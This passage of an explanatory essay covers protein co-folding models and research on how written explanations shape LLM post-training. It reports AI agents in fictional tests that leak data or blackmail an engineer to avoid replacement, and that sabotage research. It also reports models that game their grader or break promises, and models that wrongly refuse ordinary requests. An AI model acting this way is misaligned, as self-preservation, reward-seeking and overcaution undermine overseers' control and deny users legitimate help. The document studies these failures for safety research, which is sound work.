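The training data help explain this. Public databases of protein structures mostly contain complexes that formed and that scientists could image, with few examples of a familiar protein that can no longer bind a familiar ligand. Adding more successful complexes would teach a model little about when binding fails. Co-folding models also have to output a position for every ligand they receive, so a prediction inside an altered pocket does not necessarily mean that the model predicts that binding is likely.

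One weakness of the tests is that evolution would rarely produce a protein with a dozen such changes. The altered protein might not fold into the same shape, and Masters and colleagues judged the predictions by physical principles without making the proteins in a laboratory. The failures are good evidence that the models do not always apply those principles, but they do not show how often the models would be wrong about proteins that chemists study.

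Škrinjar and colleagues addressed this more practical question in 2025, using about 2,600 real complexes published after the models' training data ended. Accuracy fell as the complexes became less similar to those in training. Models that relied on memory would show this decline, but so would models that had learned some physics and needed more examples of unfamiliar chemistry. The altered pockets help to distinguish these explanations because they change the physics while keeping the protein familiar.

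Developers have since added both knowledge and new kinds of data. Boltz-2, released in 2025, can use physical constraints to steer its predictions away from overlapping atoms. It was also trained on laboratory measurements of how strongly molecules bind, including examples that do not bind. These measurements provide direct evidence about whether a ligand binds at all. The constraints do not determine this, though they can make the ligand's predicted position more plausible.

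A model with imperfect physics can still help chemists find drugs. In tests on known complexes, structures predicted by the earlier AlphaFold 2 were less useful than experimental ones for working out how ligands bind. But *Large scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across 557 Mac1-ligand complexes* reports that when researchers searched for new ligands, both kinds of structure led them to similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality. Laboratory tests could then confirm which candidates worked, a check not available for a forecast of the climate in 2100.

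## Training language models on examples that fit more than one rule

Because a language model learns from text, its developers can write down what they want in the training data, whereas a set of labelled bird photographs can't include a note explaining that the labels refer to objects. How much the developers need to write depends on what the rest of the training leaves undecided.

A chat model first learns to predict text from books and the web in pretraining, and post-training then turns it into an assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate sample conversations with good answers, called demonstrations. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a grader (a person, a program or another model) scores them.

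Demonstrations can fit several principles. If they show an assistant refusing every request to forge a receipt, a model could learn that forgery is dishonest, that it might embarrass the developer, or that financial words call for a refusal. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found a case that looks like the third, in which Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused an ordinary programming request that mentioned invoices and vouchers.

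Rewards create another ambiguity, because a model may learn to do either what its developers intended or whatever it predicts the grader will reward. Both rules produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, just as CoinRun agents earned the same reward for reaching the coin and for reaching the end of the level. Friedl and colleagues' theorem about honest answers concerns this kind of ambiguity.

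### Identical cheese preferences, different values

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether written explanations can determine which principle a model learns when its training examples fit more than one. A model spec is a developer's document describing how a model should behave. Their method adds a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning, in which the model trains on many synthetic documents that discuss the spec.

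In a small demonstration, Li and colleagues used fine-tuning conversations that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. Someone might prefer these cheeses because they are cheap and easy to find, because they are American, or because of their taste. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another by pro-American values. They trained two copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model, each on documents about one of the specs, and then fine-tuned both on the same cheese conversations.

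The copy trained on the affordability documents preferred cheaper and more accessible things in art, transport and fashion. The other copy more often took pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. These results were averages over four training seeds. Copies trained on the documents without the cheese conversations showed the values less strongly, so the conversations contributed to the result even though they couldn't determine which value the model learned. More cheese conversations of the same kind would have fitted both explanations equally well.

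### Agents that face replacement

Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. In a set of fictional scenarios, a model working as a company's email agent discovers that the company may replace it. It could prevent this by doing something harmful, such as leaking confidential data. The fine-tuning data contained only short conversations in which the assistant followed the spec, with no tools or long tasks. The spec included, among other things, an explanation of how a fear of being shut down can distort judgement.

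Using both the documents and the fine-tuning reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68 to 5 percent for the open model Qwen2.5-32B, and from 54 to 7 percent for its successor, Qwen3-32B. Neither alone reduced the rate nearly as much. Fine-tuning on conversations that also contained the assistant's written reasoning was a stronger alternative, but still left rates of 48 and 14 percent.

Fine-tuning without the documents improved as the data grew. Li and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning conversations from 1,250 to 80,000 while keeping the documents at 41 million tokens. Adding the documents helped at every size they tested, and Qwen2.5-32B then needed only about a fortieth as much fine-tuning data for a similar result. But for Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning eventually matched the results with documents, and both methods brought harmful actions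 close to zero. At that point the test was too easy to show any remaining difference, and this comparison used only one seed. Enough demonstrations can therefore replace the documents in some cases, although written reasoning also includes an explanation of why an answer is right. The fortyfold saving also leaves out the compute needed to generate the documents and train on them.

Li and colleagues also compared two ways of expanding the same five-rule spec: explaining the values behind each rule, or adding a longer list of detailed subrules. Both additions reduced harmful actions. They also reduced how often a model reinterpreted its safety rules to justify doing harm. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate of such reinterpretation fell from 20 percent to 2 percent with explanations and to 12 percent with subrules.

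### Good behaviour with and without good reasons

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from explanations. They studied Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime in fictional tests. They first generated thousands of similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses in which the assistant behaved well. The table gives approximate amounts of data and the average rate of misbehaviour on the three tests.

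| Extra training | Tokens | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour and better reasoning | 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more data | 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The assistant behaved well in all of these examples, so the improvement from 15 to 3 percent came from how it explained itself. To get better explanations, Kutasov and colleagues gave the model instructions while it generated the responses, for example to think carefully about the role of AI agents and to be open about uncertainty. They removed the instructions before training, so the instructions affected training only through the responses.

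In the advice conversations, the user had the dilemma and the assistant only gave advice, so they were less like the tests. They still worked as well as 28 times as much data about similar dilemmas. The model trained on them also did better on a separate automated audit of many kinds of misbehaviour, so the improvement was less likely to be specific to the three tests. The quality of the answers mattered too. In the last step of preparing the data, Claude rewrote each answer to match its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should act and why. Without this step, the misbehaviour rate was 19 percent.

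Kutasov and colleagues think the original problem arose because Claude's safety training consisted almost entirely of conversations without tools. In an unfamiliar situation, in their view, the model relied on what pretraining, including science fiction, had taught it to expect of an AI. The model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation. In another experiment, training a model on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well reduced its blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't specifically about blackmail.

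The documents and stories can be seen as supplying an inductive bias, because they changed what the model did where its safety training gave no clear answer. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning on safety tasks. However, most of the experiments used Anthropic's small and medium-sized models, and Kutasov and colleagues have no systematic evidence on how the methods' effects change with scale.

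### Whether explanatory documents are data or knowledge

The model learns from explanatory documents by predicting the next token, as it does in pretraining, with no change to its architecture or loss. So someone who expects scale to be enough could reasonably call these documents broader data. They are also task-specific knowledge, because they contain the reason for the cheese preferences, which is missing from the conversations about cheese.

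The cheese experiment shows why it's useful to keep both descriptions. The two models trained on the same kind of documents and then on identical conversations, but they learned different values because the documents gave different reasons, which someone had to choose. A huge amount of text about cheese, collected with no particular purpose, might have contained both reasons, and adding more text wouldn't have shown which one the developer preferred.

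The knowledge in these documents is less specific than the 2022 claim by Teney and colleagues might suggest. One constitution can guide a model in thousands of tasks its writers never considered. Pretraining also greatly reduces the work people must do. Claude could turn a constitution into millions of tokens of advice because it had already learned the ideas in it, and Llama could extend affordability from cheese to transport because it had already learned what things tend to cost. Larger pretraining runs may make short explanations more effective, but people still have to decide what those explanations contain.

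### Accidental patterns that larger models also learn

The same sensitivity to text can make a model learn rules that nobody intended. Murray and colleagues studied this in Tülu 3, a family of chat models whose developer, Ai2, has published all the post-training data. The data come from many collections, each meant to teach a particular behaviour, and only 220 of the 940,000 demonstrations taught the model that Ai2 had made it. These also fit the rule that Ai2 makes AI models in general, and Tülu 3 sometimes claimed that Ai2 had made other companies' models.

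Another collection taught the model to correct false assumptions. About 250 of its examples were questions about when someone invented something he had not, such as when James Watt invented the airplane. Tülu 3 learned to reject questions in this format, so it denied that Benjamin Franklin had invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues then trained models with fewer of these corrections, or with added questions about true inventions. Both changes made the models deny fewer true inventions, and the models still rejected over 90 percent of the questions about false ones. The added questions worked because, like photographs of pigeons on pavements, they were cases where the intended rule and the accidental one gave different answers.

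Tülu 3 has versions with 8 billion, 70 billion and 405 billion parameters. All three learned from the same demonstrations and had similar later training, so comparing them comes close to isolating the effect of size. Murray and colleagues measured three accidental patterns, including very short answers in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model followed the patterns most consistently, but all three models clearly learned them. Later training, including reinforcement learning, strengthened some patterns in the smallest model and weakened others, but generally did not remove them.

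Newer commercial models had similar problems, which adds to the limited evidence from three patterns in one family of models. When asked whether 5 + 8 = 13, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 said no and gave the correct answer as 5 + 8 = 13. Murray and colleagues also built an automated search for prompts that make a model respond inappropriately, and examined 75 prompts for each combination of model and failure. Claude Opus 4.5, the most capable of the three Claude models they tested, wrongly refused 1 percent of its prompts, while Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 wrongly refused all of theirs. But Opus 4.5 gave unnecessary code in response to 32 percent of its prompts for that failure, more than either of the other models. Because the prompts were found by searching for failures, these percentages don't measure how often the failures happen in ordinary use.

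Written instructions helped here too. The search found far fewer failures when Murray and colleagues included the long, detailed instructions on intended behaviour that Anthropic gives Claude in its own products. Some of this effect may come from having more text before the question. Tülu 3 denied fewer true inventions when almost any conversation came first, even one containing more examples of the unwanted denials.

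### Measuring whether a model tries to please its grader

A developer can find an accidental pattern by reading a model's answers, but the answers may look perfect if the model is trying to please its grader. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research, presents a way to detect such models. It defines a model as reward-seeking if its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. In one test, the researchers asked a model for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that the grader would reward even numbers, and the model answered 4.

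A single test like this can be misleading, because a model may distrust claims in its prompt or assume that the user wants the same thing as the grader. Højmark and colleagues therefore made two copies of a model and trained each on artificial documents, such as news articles and textbooks. One copy's documents described graders that prefer list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the Python programming language, and said that users or OpenAI's leadership prefer ordinary loops. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The measure is

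$$\text{grader gap} = P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{grader prefers it}) - P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{grader prefers loops})$$

The gap is positive if the model tends to follow the grader, negative if it tends to follow the other party, and near zero if neither has much influence.

Højmark and colleagues measured this gap in several versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different points in a single reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. The gap tended to grow during training. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users against OpenAI's leadership, the gap stayed small and fairly flat. This makes it less likely that the gap grew simply because later versions were better at learning from documents.

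In another test, the model could keep a promise to a supervisor or break it to finish a task. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) gives the results for an earlier and a later version.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task |
|---|---|---|
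| Earlier | 24% | 40% |
| Later | 9% | 87% |

If developers had tested the model only when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, the later version would have looked more trustworthy than the earlier one. The difference between the two conditions rose from 16 to 78 percentage points.

To check their measure, Højmark and colleagues applied it to a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b that other researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its grading. Its average gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The o3 results come from one training run and don't describe the released model, which had safety training. In that run, however, more training of the same kind strengthened a rule that the developers did not want. Højmark and colleagues warn that this rule may be hard to remove, because punishing bad behaviour may only change what the model believes the grader rewards.

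### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a habit that merely accompanies good answers. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses this with the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If training makes each answer more or less common in proportion to its reward r, the average level of a trait z changes by

$$\Delta \bar z = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(r,z)}{\bar r}$$

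Suppose half of a model's answers are formal, and 60 percent of the formal answers but 50 percent of the informal ones earn a reward of 1, while the rest earn nothing. Selection by reward then raises the share of formal answers from 50 to about 54.5 percent, whether or not formality helped the model answer correctly. The full equation has another term for changes in the trait that don't come from selection. In an experiment on school mathematics problems, researchers tracked patterns of activity inside a model. A pattern's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction in which training moved the pattern, but the size of the change could differ.

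The same reasoning suggests that more varied training could make reward-seeking more common. *Physics of RL*, an online essay, explores this in a simple mathematical model. Let p be the probability that the AI reasons about its reward on a given task, s its expected reward when it does, and l its expected reward when it relies on habits specific to that task. Its overall expected reward is

$$R = ps + (1-p)\,l$$

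The gradient of R with respect to the log odds of reward-seeking is p(1 − p)(s − l), or about 0.0003 when p = 0.001, s = 0.8 and l = 0.5. With respect to the log odds of success through local habits, it is (1 − p)l(1 − l), or about 0.25, which is more than 800 times as large. If training follows this gradient and both log odds respond equally to it, the habits improve quickly and may remove the advantage of reward-seeking before it becomes common.

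Suppose there are a thousand different tasks, and that learning to seek reward on one carries over fully to the others while local habits don't carry over at all. The pressure towards reward-seeking adds up across the tasks to about 0.3, slightly more than the pressure to improve the habits for any one of them. In the essay's simulations, reward-seeking could win from a very low starting probability if there were enough different tasks. The rarer reward-seeking was at the start, the more tasks were needed, roughly following a power law.

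This result assumes that thinking about reward improves the AI's score and transfers between tasks at least as well as other skills do. The essay calls some of its assumptions unrealistic and proposes testing them on small language models. In December 2026, van der Weij and colleagues published *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* with Apollo Research, which gives a more general mathematical framework for describing which training pressures make a trait more common. They checked the framework in several training setups.

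If the essay is right about varied training, broader data can resolve one ambiguity while making another worse. Training on many different tasks can teach a model not to depend on the details of any one task, but the intended goal and the grader's approval may still coincide in every task. Varied training needn't favour reward-seeking in particular, though, because honest reasoning or skill at arithmetic can also help across many tasks.

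### Rewarding honesty and caution across many subjects

Some of the best evidence that good behaviour can spread in this way comes from OpenAI. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (June 2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5 percent of a model's reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for 15 traits, including truthfulness, openness to correction and avoiding unnecessary risks. A comparison model received the same amount of training on the standard data alone.

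The model with the added conversations did better on 44 of 53 tests of safety and usefulness, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. In a stricter version of the experiment, where all the added conversations were about health, the model still improved on 17 of 19 tests. For example, it scored 0.40 for avoiding cheating on impossible programming tasks, while the comparison model scored 0.14.

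Rewarding the traits significantly improved results on seven of ten tests. When Jagadeesh and colleagues used the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and following instructions, none of the ten results improved significantly, so the conversations alone did not produce the improvements. Each conversation came with criteria for a good response, such as retracting a medical claim that the model could not verify. These criteria supplied information about what the developers wanted, and that information affected the model's behavior on subjects far from those in the conversations.

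One drawback was that the model refused 2.7 percent of everyday requests, up from 1.5 percent. The improvements also don't rule out reward-seeking, since a model could learn that graders favour honest and cautious answers and then recognise when it is being tested. To reduce this concern, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at 16 tests based on data from real use. The model improved on 14 of them, but by an average of 3.6 points, well below the overall figure. They did not measure the grader gap, which was introduced a month later.

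Outside researchers have partly reproduced the results. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) obtained similar improvements with GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model from OpenAI. They created their own training data because OpenAI had not released the data it used. The effects were much weaker with other models. Samyani and Jozdien suggest that their artificial data may not have been good enough for those models, and that newer models had less room to improve.

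### Requests with several reasonable readings

Even a model with the intended values has to work out what each user wants. When a request is incomplete, coding models often write ten programs that all behave the same way. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* also measured how often this shared interpretation was wrong. On MBPP, a set of short Python tasks, it was wrong for about one in ten of the original requests. After researchers made the requests ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, it was wrong for 23 to 55 percent, depending on the model and the type of change.

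One of the original requests asked for a function that finds the maximum value in a list of mixed types. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote functions that returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest whole number. Both readings are sensible, so better programming skill would not have helped the model determine which one the user meant. Greater general ability also didn't help much when the requests were altered to make them ambiguous. Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate on a single attempt fell from 79.7 to 44.0 percent, while that of Qwen3-32B, a smaller open model, fell from 76.5 to 39.0 percent.

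A model can get the missing information by asking. In a simulation, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question whenever the programs it wrote behaved differently from one another. A second language model, which knew the intended program, played the user and answered. The success rate on ambiguous MBPP requests rose from 36.4 to 51.3 percent, still far below the 75.8 percent for the original requests. On contradictory requests, it rose only from 11.2 to 13.8 percent. Unlike the simulated user, real users may not always know the correct answer.

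Much of the remaining gap came from missing clarifying questions. For 23 percent of the ambiguous requests, all ten programs followed the same wrong interpretation, so nothing triggered a question. When the programs differed, the question covered only that difference. If two programs handled an empty list differently but both got the main task wrong, a question about empty lists would not correct the main error. Generating 25 programs instead of ten revealed a few more differences but took two and a half times as much computation.

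Questions were more useful on HumanEval, another set of programming tasks, where they raised the success rate on incomplete requests from 71.4 to 82.9 percent, close to the 84.1 percent for the original requests. HumanEval requests usually include examples of inputs with the correct outputs, which supply some of what the descriptions leave out. For the function that finds a maximum, one example would have been enough if it showed the expected output for a list whose largest number was a decimal.
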